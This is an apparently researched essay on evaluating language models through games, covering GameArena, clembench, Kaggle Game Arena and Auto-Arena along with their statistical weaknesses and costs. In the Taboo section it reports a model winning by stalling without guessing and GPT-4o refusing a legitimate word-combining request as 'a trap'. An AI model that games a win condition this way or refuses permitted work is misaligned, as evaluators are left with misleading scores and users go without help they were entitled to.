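Claude's five verdicts on the teacher were possibly false, possibly false, possibly true, possibly true and true, which are scored 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The changes add up to 3, so the penalty is $3/4$, or 0.75. Lower is supposed to be better, but a model that answers "unknown" every time gets a perfect 0. The penalty also rises when a model sensibly changes its mind in response to new evidence.

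Hu and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation between the round number and the verdict's distance from the truth. Their printed formula omits the step of converting distances to ranks. If the statement in the teacher session was true, the formula as printed gives −1.15 for that session, but a correlation can't be lower than −1. The published averages are within the possible range, so the team may have used the standard calculation.

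### Which kind of reasoning?

Hu and colleagues assign these measures to different skills. Akinator is meant to test deduction, Taboo is meant to test abduction (finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence), and Bluffing is meant to test induction (generalizing from observations). All three are also meant to test multi-hop reasoning, which combines several pieces of information.

Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, object that these categories overlap. They consider Akinator closer to abduction than deduction, because the model looks for the most plausible object given uncertain answers. The guitar session supports their view, since "probably no" to metal doesn't logically exclude anything, and many electric guitars have metal parts.

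The measures also overlap. In Akinator, GameArena counts the recall rate as multi-hop reasoning and the round in which the secret first appears as deduction. But if the secret first appears in round 10 of 20 and stays on the model's list, the recall rate is automatically 11 out of 20. The two numbers can differ if the secret later drops off the list, but both come from the same lists and mostly measure how soon the model thinks of the answer.

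### The study of 2024

Between July and September 2024, Hu and colleagues collected 2,240 sessions with paid players. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2.

The wording of a model's instructions can affect how well it plays, so the team prepared five system prompts for each game using DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for effective prompts. Each of the five models in turn guided the search by judging the quality of the questions and answers that a prompt produced. LLM judges therefore helped choose the prompts used in the games, although they didn't decide who won. Each session used one of these prompts at random, which prevented a model from playing only under the instructions it had selected, though a prompt may still suit some models better than others.

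The table gives each model's average win rate and its standard deviation across the five prompts.

| Model | Akinator | Taboo | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

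The replayed games gave somewhat different results. The last column shows the average distance, on the five-step scale, between the model's final verdict in Bluffing and the truth.

| Model | Akinator: recall | Akinator: disparity | Taboo: recall | Bluffing: hopping | Bluffing: final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.8% | 0.57 | 68.9% | 0.20 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 0.55 | 55.8% | 0.44 | 2.06 |
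| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.8% | 0.58 | 55.6% | 0.23 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.9% | 0.60 | 71.2% | 0.48 | 2.57 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 6.5% | 0.62 | 66.3% | 0.27 | 1.53 |

Claude did best on most of these measures. The disparity ratios hardly differ between the models. All five averages are close to 0.57, which corresponds to a question that splits a list about 78 to 22.

GameArena reports that Gemini's secret word was among the top ten guesses in 56.3% of its Taboo lists but anywhere on the list in only 55.6%, which is impossible. Mistral has no figure for how early it first gave the right verdict in Bluffing, because it never gave one. The averages for first appearance therefore seem to leave out sessions in which the right answer never appears, which could make a model that finds only the easy answers look quick.

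### How much 149 games can show

Three games and five models make 15 combinations, so an even division of the 2,240 sessions gives about 149 for each. For a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{149}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two models is larger, at about 11 points, because both win rates are uncertain. Claude's lead of 0.55 to 0.49 over GPT-4o in Akinator is only 6 points, so it doesn't show which model was better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the study would have needed about 1,100 sessions per model in this one game. For comparison, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 900,000 hands for their poker rankings, which is practical only because no people take part.

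The standard deviations in the table of win rates measure how much the results varied between prompts. With about 30 sessions per prompt, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of around 9 points. Most of the published values are only somewhat higher. The clearest exception is Llama's 22 points in Bluffing, where the wording of the prompt probably mattered a great deal.

Prompt effects make even some large gaps uncertain. Claude beat Llama in Bluffing by 23 points, twice the margin of error if every session is independent. But if we treat the five prompts as a sample of those the team could have used, the standard error of that gap is about 11 points, which makes the result borderline. In Taboo, only 6 points separate the best model from the worst, too few to rank them. The only clear result is that Mistral failed almost completely in the other two games.

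### Two checks of consistency

Players chose their own secrets in Akinator and Bluffing, so one model might have faced easier ones than another. To test this, graduate students selected two sets of 50 sessions for each game, covering varied topics. The win rates in the two sets were very similar. For example, Claude's were 0.56 and 0.53 in Akinator and 0.68 and 0.70 in Bluffing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the number of sessions per model is unclear and the sets overlap. If five models shared 50 sessions, each would have played about ten, and its win rate would normally move in steps of about 0.1, not take values such as 0.56 or 0.02. Both Akinator sets contain a pool float, a desktop computer, a cutting board and a microwave, and both Bluffing sets contain a claim to own more than 200 succulents and cacti.

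The two sets agree more closely than chance would normally allow. Leaving out Mistral, the eight pairs of win rates differ by an average of 2.6 points. Two independent samples of 50 games per model would typically differ by about 8 points by chance alone, and two halves of the study's entire data would still differ by about 6.5. Hu and colleagues write that they hand-curated sets in which the secrets are diverse and the outcomes "show high consistency". The quoted phrase may only describe the result, but it could also mean that they chose the sets partly because the outcomes matched, in which case the comparison wouldn't test consistency.

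The other check uses Kendall's tau to compare GameArena's rankings with those of established tests. Tau is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ranking models by the results from replaying Akinator gave a tau of 0.8 with each of two reasoning tests, LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA. Ranking them by Akinator win rate gave 0.6 with both.

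Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways. Five of these rankings have a tau of at least 0.8 with a given ranking, so a random order would reach that level 4% of the time. Fourteen have a tau of at least 0.6, so a random order would reach that level 12% of the time. Hu and colleagues give much smaller probabilities, 0.6% and 2.9%, because their formula treats the ten pairs of models as independent. The pairs are dependent because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. By the exact count, a tau of 0.6 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

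The evidence is weaker still because LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA ranked these five models in the same order, so agreeing with both counts as only one result. Much of the agreement also comes from Mistral, which was last on both tests. Without Mistral, the tau for Akinator's win rates falls from 0.6 to 0.33, a value that more than a third of random orders would reach.

Replaying Taboo also gave a tau of 0.8, but the ranking behind it is puzzling. It puts GPT-4o second, Gemini third and Llama fourth. But Llama was second and Gemini last in how early the secret word first appeared, and Gemini was second in the word's final position on the list. Ranking the models by these two measures would have given taus of 0.4 and 0.6, respectively.

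### Winning without guessing, losing without a verdict

A model can win Taboo by working out the word from the clues, by saying the word and then identifying it, or by avoiding the word until the player runs out of questions. Only the first clearly requires the reasoning the game is supposed to test. In the second, once the monitor has reported that the model's last reply contained the word, the model only has to pick a likely candidate from that reply.

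Avoiding the word may require no reasoning. In one session, the player told Mistral that the secret came from a field. Mistral kept asking for more clues, then told the player to ask a question, and the two began discussing who was supposed to be asking. Mistral won without making a guess. In another session, GPT-4o recognized that the player wanted it to combine parts of two names and refused, saying it might be a trap.

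Hu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and use it to explain why Taboo's win rates disagree with other rankings. They rely instead on the replayed games, where refusing doesn't help. GPT-4o had the highest win rate but put the secret word on only 56% of its lists, compared with 71% for Llama. Relying on the replays is reasonable, but it means that the result of the game is no longer a useful score for Taboo.

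Bluffing has the opposite problem, because a model that never gives a verdict always loses. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's win rate of zero to its failure to follow instructions and give a final verdict in time. But their published prompt allows a verdict "only if you are sufficiently confident", so a cautious model could follow the instructions and lose every game. The prompt also discourages a verdict before the fifth question, which explains why all five models used nearly all the rounds and why the number of rounds doesn't measure their skill.

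In the replayed games, Mistral's average final distance from the truth, 1.53, was second only to Claude's, but this doesn't show that it was good at detecting lies, because the measure rewards caution. "Unknown" is always two steps from the truth, so a program that always answered "unknown" would score 2.0 and beat both GPT-4o and Llama. In Akinator, Mistral's problem probably went beyond format, because it also had the lowest recall rate when the team asked for its guesses directly. Its good recall in Taboo suggests that it could use a player's clues better than it could ask for information.

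*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a later test based on another version of Twenty Questions, reports such failures more clearly. A program ends the game and counts it as a loss if a model that checks the questions rejects three in a row. This happened to GPT-5 mini in 36.4% of games. Leaving those games out raised its success rate to 35.8%, from what must have been about 23%. Publishing both the share of games ended this way and the success rate in the rest lets readers distinguish breaking the format from failing to find the answer.

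### The player's word

In Akinator and Bluffing, only the player can confirm the result. If the model fails in Akinator, the site asks the player to name the secret object, which Hu and colleagues describe as a protection against cheating. This can expose a player whose earlier answers don't fit the object, but not one who rejects a correct guess and then names something similar.

Bluffing has no such check, and personal claims are usually impossible to verify. In the curated sessions, one player claimed to have green skin and another claimed to have met Albert Einstein at university at the age of 20. Einstein died in 1955. Both claims are presumably bluffs, which the game allows, but the score depends on the players admitting it afterwards. A few entries, such as "Cantonese" and "Donald Trump", aren't statements that could be true or false.

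Random misreporting by players would only narrow the gaps between models, as with GPT-4's errors on MT-Bench. If players reported 10% of results wrongly at random, the gaps would shrink by a fifth. Misreporting could change the ranking if it were more common for some models than for others, for example if players were less willing to admit defeat by a model that annoyed them.

The study also doesn't report the share of true statements, so the chance level for the win rates in Bluffing is unknown. If 70% of the statements were true, a model that always answered "true" would win 70% of the games, more than Claude did. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) avoids both problems. In that study, a person talks to a human and a model and decides which is the human. If the person guessed at random, the model would win 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character,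 won 73% of the time. The player can't misreport the result, because the player's verdict decides whether the model wins.

### Guesses in play and guesses on request

Hu and colleagues describe the replayed lists as a way to reveal the model's hidden thoughts. The delay alone doesn't make the lists less reliable, because these models kept nothing from a game except its text. Restoring the text and settings put them back in the same situation, provided the company hadn't changed the model. But writing a ranked list is a new task, and there is no evidence that the model had such a list when it chose its question.

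The guitar session contains a small sign of the difference. When Gemini produced its list after question 13, it added that it would next ask whether people typically pluck the strings. In the actual game, it had asked whether the object was a guitar. Random variation in the model's output could explain this, but if so, the list is also only one of several the model might have produced.

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) measured how much such answers vary. Its models play Mafia, a game of hidden roles, and answer private questions on copies of the conversation, so the questions can't affect the game. The researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points. Of the 90 pairs of answers from the same point, 42 disagreed, mostly during introductions and the game's night phase. Yet in 30 games, models voted against the player they had just named as their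 top suspect 86.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for random choices. Answers on request can therefore predict behavior well, even though a single answer may be unstable. GameArena's lists would be more informative if its team had collected several at each round.

Other studies also find that stated beliefs are useful but incomplete. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, what they would do. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probabilities were already taken into account, so the probabilities left out some information the models had. The improvement was only slight for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that capable models state informative probabilities but don't always act on them. In *Why Do LLMs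 Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models failed to turn accurate estimates into good moves, even after stating those estimates.

A game's result can be just as misleading. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) had models play a form of chess in which the opponent can secretly make any piece the one that must be captured. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where that piece was. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave one square 70%, another 20% and a third 0%. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that was the secret piece. Across two batches of games, Gemini captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be the secret one, and only one of them was.

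No method that Joshi tried could reliably locate the piece better than chance against this opponent, so the model's overconfidence was a bigger mistake than its failure to find the piece. But the game shows why GameArena's second stage is useful. Win rates show whether a model succeeded with a real opponent, and the lists show how much it could infer from the clues when asked. Neither directly records the reasoning that led to a move.

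### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with new players or newer models, so its results cover only five models from 2024. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) is a different project with a similar name, a collection of board and card games that a program runs. The GameArena team later built *lmgame-Bench*, which tests 13 models on six video games without human opponents.

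Later versions of Twenty Questions also replace the human player. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), one copy of GPT-4o receives the secret and answers the questions, and a second copy judges. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, a small Qwen model answers and checks the questions. Replacing the human player makes more games possible and removes the risk of dishonest play, but a model that misinterprets a question can mislead its opponent, as a careless person can.

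## Games without people: programs as referees

GameArena needed a paid player for every session and often relied on that player to report the result. Other tests avoid both problems by having models play against each other or with copies of themselves, while a program, the game master, acts as referee. The results depend on how well the program applies the rules and on which models are playing.

### A game of Taboo, message by message

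*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) introduced the cooperative version of Taboo mentioned earlier. The clue-giver and the guesser are usually copies of the same model, and all their messages go through the game master.

The game master first sends the clue-giver the rules, the target word and a few related words that are also forbidden. If the target is "ugly", these might be "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The reply must begin with the label "CLUE" and avoid the forbidden words.

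In a game reproduced by Schlangen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B described the target word as something that isn't pleasing to the eye and often makes a bad impression. The game master checked the reply, explained the game to a second copy of Llama and passed on the clue. The second copy had to reply with the label "GUESS" and a single word, and it chose "eyesore". The game master found that this didn't match the target and asked the first copy for another clue.

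The guesser has three tries. If it finds the word on try $t$, the game scores

$$\text{quality} = \frac{100}{t}$$

A correct guess scores 100 points on the first try, 50 on the second and 33 on the third. If all three guesses are wrong, the score is 0. The program does not have to judge the clue itself, because a good clue leads to an early correct guess.

### Unfinished games

If a reply lacks its label, the game master can't process it and aborts the game, which then counts as neither won nor lost. This happened in a game with the target "Israel", when the clue-giver left out "CLUE". Chalamalasetti and colleagues made the game master strict on purpose, preferring to reject replies with small deviations rather than write a program that tries to interpret them. In another clembench game, a general reminder to answer carefully was sometimes enough to make a model use the right label.

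clembench therefore reports two numbers for each game: the share of games completed and the average quality of those games. The table shows the Taboo results from 2023. The last column multiplies the two numbers, which has the same effect as giving every unfinished game a zero.

| Clue-giver and guesser | Games completed | Quality of completed games | Quality with unfinished games as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
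| GPT-4 and GPT-4 | 94.9% | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 93.6 | 61.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 72.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 69.5% | 62.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 28.8% | 76.5 | 22.0 |
| Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-13B | 5.1% | 100.0 | 5.1 |

Vicuna completed only three of 59 games but guessed the word on the first try in all three, so its quality score was perfect. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played about equally well when they finished a game, but GPT-3.5 finished more than twice as many. The quality score's ranking of the better pairs can also be misleading. GPT-4 paired with GPT-3.5 scored higher than two copies of GPT-4 but left a third of its games unfinished, most often those with rare words, which are also harder to guess.

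Clembench multiplies the average share of games completed by the average quality to get a single number for the whole collection, the clemscore. This is more generous than counting unfinished games as zero. Vicuna completed more than half of its games of Wordle, another word puzzle, without solving any. The formula combines that completion rate with Vicuna's perfect quality in Taboo. Vicuna's clemscore was 4.24, but it would have been only about 1.2 if unfinished games had counted as zero.

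The share of games completed also depends on more than following the format. In Taboo, using a forbidden word aborts the game too, and avoiding such words is the main skill the game tests. Reporting missing labels and forbidden words as different errors would separate format mistakes from failures of that skill.

### What a keyword monitor misses and what it wrongly flags

The game master can miss a violation. Llama's clue for "ugly" used "pleasing", which is part of the forbidden word "displeasing". The 2023 rules ban parts and variants of the forbidden words, so by their wording the clue was illegal, but the game master passed it on.

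A stricter check for forbidden words catches more violations but can also reject allowed clues. A program that looks only for the exact word "ugly" will miss "ugliness", while one that looks for the forbidden word's letters anywhere in the clue will wrongly flag "party" when the forbidden word is "art". Reducing each word to its stem solves some of these cases, but a common method gives "universe" and "university" the same stem. None of these checks would catch a clue that translates the word or hints at it with a rhyme.

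The official app for Codenames, a board game with one-word clues, fails to block some obvious word forms and blocks some creative clues for no good reason. Codenames' *Rules and clues* asks players to report both kinds of error. To settle disputes, it counts every clue the app accepts as valid. This makes the rule exact but lets players gain an advantage by finding gaps in the filter.

In a benchmark, a missed violation gives a model points it didn't earn, while a false alarm ends a legitimate game. False alarms also hurt models that write longer clues more. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless words, it would stop about 10% of ten-word clues but 26% of thirty-word clues. Repeating the games wouldn't expose the fault, so someone has to read a sample of them.

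Translation adds another source of error, because the translated instructions must still match the program's checks. If the prompt translates a label loosely, a model that follows the prompt can fail the check. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) ran 14 clembench games in 30 languages. One model translated the games, another company's model compared the prompts with the checks, and native speakers verified six of the languages.

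GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in English, far above GPT-4's 59.5 on the smaller 2023 collection. Its lowest score was 74.1 in Romanian, which was not one of the six verified languages. Either the model or the translation could be responsible for that score. However, every translation was playable, since at least one model completed 86% or more of its games in each language.

Despite these errors, a program is usually a safer referee than one of the players. *GameEval* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a guessing game in which the model that knows the secret word must also announce when its partner has guessed it. When games began without a description of the word, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrongly ended 19% of them before its partner had guessed correctly, and GPT-4 wrongly ended 3%. A program that compares each guess with the secret word avoids this mistake.

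### Chess: legal moves and strong moves

The September 2026 report on Kaggle Game Arena covers 11 models from five companies, all current in February. The models played chess, poker and Werewolf through text, though not every model played every game. On each turn, a program described the game so far and the model replied with one action.

In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each color, so neither has the advantage of moving first more often. The model receives the position and all earlier moves but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the program reports only that the move was illegal. A model that fails to make a legal move four times in a row loses the game.

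The other games have lighter penalties for such errors. In poker, a second illegal action in a row counts as a check if there is no bet to answer, and otherwise as a fold, which gives up the hand. In Werewolf, a model loses only its turn if the program repeatedly can't read its replies.

Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess with a rating of 1,325 (95% range 1,217 to 1,428), followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1,297 (1,205 to 1,405). The ranges overlap too much to tell which was better. Both were far ahead of o3 (1,009) and GPT-5.2 (933). Given its 392-point rating lead, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 90% of the available points in games against GPT-5.2.

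Part of this gap comes from how well the models keep track of the board. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two lowest-rated models, regularly needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, possibly because the models had memorized common openings. One frequent mistake was leaving the king in check.

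Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also noticed that the models kept choosing the same opening, the Sicilian Defense. To check whether familiarity with that opening explained the ranking, they ran a second tournament that started from 20 popular openings. The two Gemini models swapped places, and the other nine kept their order.

### Poker: dealing every hand twice

Luck has a much larger role in poker. Ten models played two-player Texas Hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each of the 45 pairs. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make at the start of a hand. Both players start every hand with chips worth 100 big blinds, so an early win gives no advantage later. The score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands.

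To reduce the effect of luck, the program deals each sequence of 100 hands twice, with the models in opposite seats. Suppose model A gets the stronger cards in one hand and wins 30 chips from model B. When the hand is dealt again, B gets the stronger cards but wins only 20 chips. A is then 10 chips ahead over two hands, or 5 per hand, even though both models have held the same cards.

If $d$ is A's advantage in skill, $L$ is the luck of the deal, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the remaining chance effects, A's average result is

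$$\frac{(d + L + e_1) + (d - L + e_2)}{2} = d + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}$$

The luck of the deal cancels out in this simple model. In practice some luck remains, because the language models may bet differently the second time and risk more chips on a favorable card. They also see all earlier hands in the sequence, including their opponent's cards, and can adapt. The large number of hands reduces this noise.

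GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (95% range 40 to 54) and won most of its matches against each opponent. Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands (95% range 11 to 19), which is very unlikely to be due to bad luck.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to cautious play. When the opponent raised before any shared cards were dealt, Gemini folded its big blind 43.8% of the time, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. But raising often wasn't enough on its own, since GPT-5 mini raised first with 98.3% of its hands when it had the chance and lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, by far the worst result.

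GPT-5 mini also strongly affected the other models' scores, because one player's loss is another's gain. It accounted for about two thirds of the combined losses in the table of results, and games against it added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each other model's overall score. Grok 4 came third with +27.1, although it beat only three of its nine opponents in most of their matches. Without GPT-5 mini, some of the profits would shrink and the order might change.

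Even the weakest player overall can be hard for a particular model to beat. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in chess. Winning the most chips across the whole field is different from having a good record against each opponent, so a poker leaderboard should show both.

### Werewolf: comparing models in the same role

Werewolf is a game of hidden roles for eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose someone to eliminate each night. The other six are villagers, including a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who protects one player from attack. During the day, everyone discusses and votes on whom to exile. The villagers win if they exile both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as remaining villagers.

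Under the usual rules, the village had too easy a strategy, in which the seer revealed their role at once and the doctor protected them every night. With Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight roles, the village won 73.4% of 500 games. The designers stopped the doctor from protecting themselves or the same player twice in a row, changed tied votes so that they eliminated nobody, and rotated the order of speaking. The village's win rate then fell to 56.7%.

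The roles still aren't equal, so a model's raw win rate depends partly on which roles it receives. At these odds, an average model would win 53% of its games if it played a werewolf in a quarter of them, and 50% if it played one in half.

The rating avoids this by comparing models in the same role. If $v(m, r)$ is model $m$'s win rate in role $r$, the basic comparison between A and B is

$$v(A, r) - v(B, r)$$

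Any advantage from the role affects both terms and cancels out. The method then combines the comparisons, giving more weight to roles that clearly separate the models and less to differences that could be noise. It also shows which roles a model plays poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, did poorly as the seer, perhaps because they shared what they knew in ways that made other players suspicious.

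Luck with teammates also affects a model's results, and only a large number of games reduces that effect. The eight models played 31,472 games, which gives each about 3,900 games as the seer if the roles were divided evenly. The standard error of a win rate near one half would then be about 0.8 percentage points, so small differences between models in the same role are still uncertain.

Gemini 3 Pro came first again in Werewolf, but the models were much closer together than in chess. On an Elo scale, it led GPT-5 mini by 151 points in Werewolf and by 800 in chess. With those leads, Gemini would be the winner in about 70% of Werewolf games where only one of the two was on the winning side, and its expected score in chess would be 99%. A Werewolf player has limited control over the outcome because there are seven others at the table, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the models had similar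 social skills.

Step-by-step measures of play were less useful in the werewolf game than in GameArena. The share of successful votes was close to 100% for every model, because players often joined the majority to avoid attention. Individual moves are also hard to score, since a werewolf who votes against a fellow werewolf may be playing well, and a villager who guesses correctly may have a good reason to hide it.

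### Good at chess, bad at poker

The table puts the three games together. A dash means that the model didn't play.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker: big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | −0.36 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23 |
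| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Among the ten models that played both chess and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is only 0.16, and the top chess model lost money at poker. The correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, with eight models in each comparison. These figures are rough because there are so few models, but they give little support to the idea of one general skill at strategy games.

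Google DeepMind runs the platform with Kaggle, and Google's models lead two of the three games. The designers also used Gemini 3 Pro to balance the rules of Werewolf. These are reasons to check the results, and others can do so because the code and game records are public. The poker results are evidence against a simple bias toward Google's models.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) converts the outcomes of ten games into pairwise results and fits a single Bradley-Terry rating. It balances the influence of each game so that one with far more rounds, such as poker, can't dominate. It also schedules fewer matches between pairs of models whose order is already clear. A single rating would hide that Gemini 3 Pro was excellent at chess and poor at poker. Lanctot therefore also describes which skills each game requires, which helps designers notice when their collection tests the same skill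 several times.

### Auto-Arena: models in every role

Most conversations have no winning move that a program can recognize. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from SciArena's) keeps the contest but replaces the program with model judges. Language models also write the questions and compete.

One model first writes questions in the same eight categories as MT-Bench. Two other models, A and B, then debate each question in three rounds. In the first round, A answers, B criticizes the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A replies. They switch roles for the second round, and in the third both criticize and question each other. Five highly ranked models then give separate verdicts, read one another's reasons and vote again. Models from the same families as the debaters can't serve as judges.

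In one debate, the question was how many ways the letters of "LETTER" can be arranged. Yi-34B got it wrong because it miscounted the repeated letters. Claude 3 Haiku pointed this out and asked about "BANANA", which has the same difficulty, and Yi made another mistake. The follow-up exposed a weakness that might have looked like a slip after a single question.

On 15 models, Auto-Arena's ranking correlated 92.14% with Arena's English ranking, compared with 88.73% for MT-Bench. In an earlier test with nine models, Auto-Arena's correlation was 91.67%. It fell to 86.67% without the debates and to 88.33% without the judges' discussion.

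These drops reflect only small changes in ranking and could easily be due to chance. Spearman's correlation depends on how far each model's rank differs between the two lists. With nine models, swapping two neighbors in an otherwise identical list lowers the correlation by 1.67 points. Removing the debates therefore lowered it by no more than three such swaps would, and removing the discussion by no more than two.

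Discussion also raised the judges' agreement from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% among people on MT-Bench. But the people voted independently, while the judges had read each other's verdicts. The judges may have corrected mistakes or followed the majority, and the increase in agreement doesn't show which. A correlation with Arena also can't reveal errors that Arena's voters share, such as a preference for long answers.

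In a more recent system, *The Metanym Game* (2026), twelve models write short templates with blanks and fill them with words from different fields. Each model then grades the other eleven models' entries from 1 to 10 on six criteria. Every anonymous entry appears beside a fixed entry with a grade of 7, which should make strict and lenient judges easier to compare but can't correct a standard that all twelve share.

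Other recent tests, such as AFFORDANCE20Q, use a model for only part of the judging and a program for the rest. This makes sense when a rule depends on meaning, as long as the researchers also measure how often the judging model is wrong.

### Playing with people

An exact score describes how a model did with the partners and opponents it had. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, argues that Werewolf tests skills AI agents need to work with people. That is plausible, since the game requires persuasion and cooperation, but all the players are models, and a model that persuades seven others may not persuade a person.

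A model may score especially well when it plays with a copy of itself, because both copies are likely to associate words in the same way. In the 2023 Taboo results, the quality score was 72.0 when GPT-3.5 gave clues to a copy of itself, but 62.6 when it gave them to GPT-4, the stronger model. Each pair completed only about 41 games, so the difference could be due to chance. The example still shows why a score describes the pair and can't be divided between the two models.

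In the simple game Concept, players point to a series of pictures to help others guess a word. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) found that people succeeded more than 90% of the time and no model more than 40%. The models struggled to work out why the other player had given a clue and to abandon a wrong first guess when more clues arrived. clembench now includes an interface that lets people take one of the roles, so researchers can test whether models that do well with copies of themselves also do well with people.

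### Skill beyond the game

A game can separate models well without measuring an ability that is useful outside the game. Schlangen and colleagues cite *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), which found that games distinguish models more finely than standard benchmarks. Chess separated Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.2 very clearly, but the chess results predicted the wrong winner at poker.

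Training experiments test more directly whether skill carries over. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on three social games, using the game results as the reward. Its win rate against a much larger model rose from 33% to 81% in those games and from 39% to 54% in three games it hadn't trained on. Some of the skill carried over, but the gain in the new games was less than a third as large.

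A 2026 competition based on clembench had less encouraging results. Teams trained models on its games, and the organizers tested them on hidden examples of familiar games and on new kinds of games. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) reports that of the 11 entries, eight improved on the familiar games, but seven did worse on the new ones than the models they started from. The four that improved on new games all started from the smallest model, which had the most room to improve.

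Li's own entry, one of those four, improved its score from 13.4 to 41.2 on familiar games, but only from 3.7 to 7.9 on new ones. It completed slightly fewer of the new games than before, and most of its gains there came from variants of Wordle, which Li had specifically trained it to play. Its average on ordinary written tests barely changed, but its scores on individual tests shifted widely. Its quality score rose from 0 to 30.5 on a set of difficult reasoning problems, while its score on a test of following instructions fell from 68.5 to 51.9.

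## What each setup costs and how it scales

GameArena's team needed ten weeks to collect 2,240 sessions with people, while Kaggle Game Arena's poker tournament ran to 900,000 hands. The cost of an evaluation depends on the fixed cost $F$ of building it, the cost $c$ of one verdict and the number of verdicts $v$:

$$\text{total cost} = F + v\,c$$

Replacing people with a model or a program lowers $c$. Designers often respond by collecting many more verdicts, so the total doesn't always fall.

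### Grading with a model

In MT-Bench's usual version, the judge grades each model's 160 answers once, so the number of calls grows in step with the number of models. Direct comparison needs many more, because the judge sees every pair of answers in both orders. For each of the two turns, $n$ models need

$$80 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times 2 = 80\,n(n-1)$$

calls. Six models need 2,400 calls per turn and a hundred need 792,000.

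*JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each. Prices now vary widely between models. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists prices per million tokens, which are words or parts of words. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.75 and $3.75.

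The table covers both turns of MT-Bench. It assumes the judge reads 1,500 tokens to grade one answer or 2,500 to compare two, and writes 500.

| Task | Calls | With Gemini 3.8 Flash | With Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 models | 960 | $3 | $38 |
| Grade 100 models | 16,000 | $48 | $640 |
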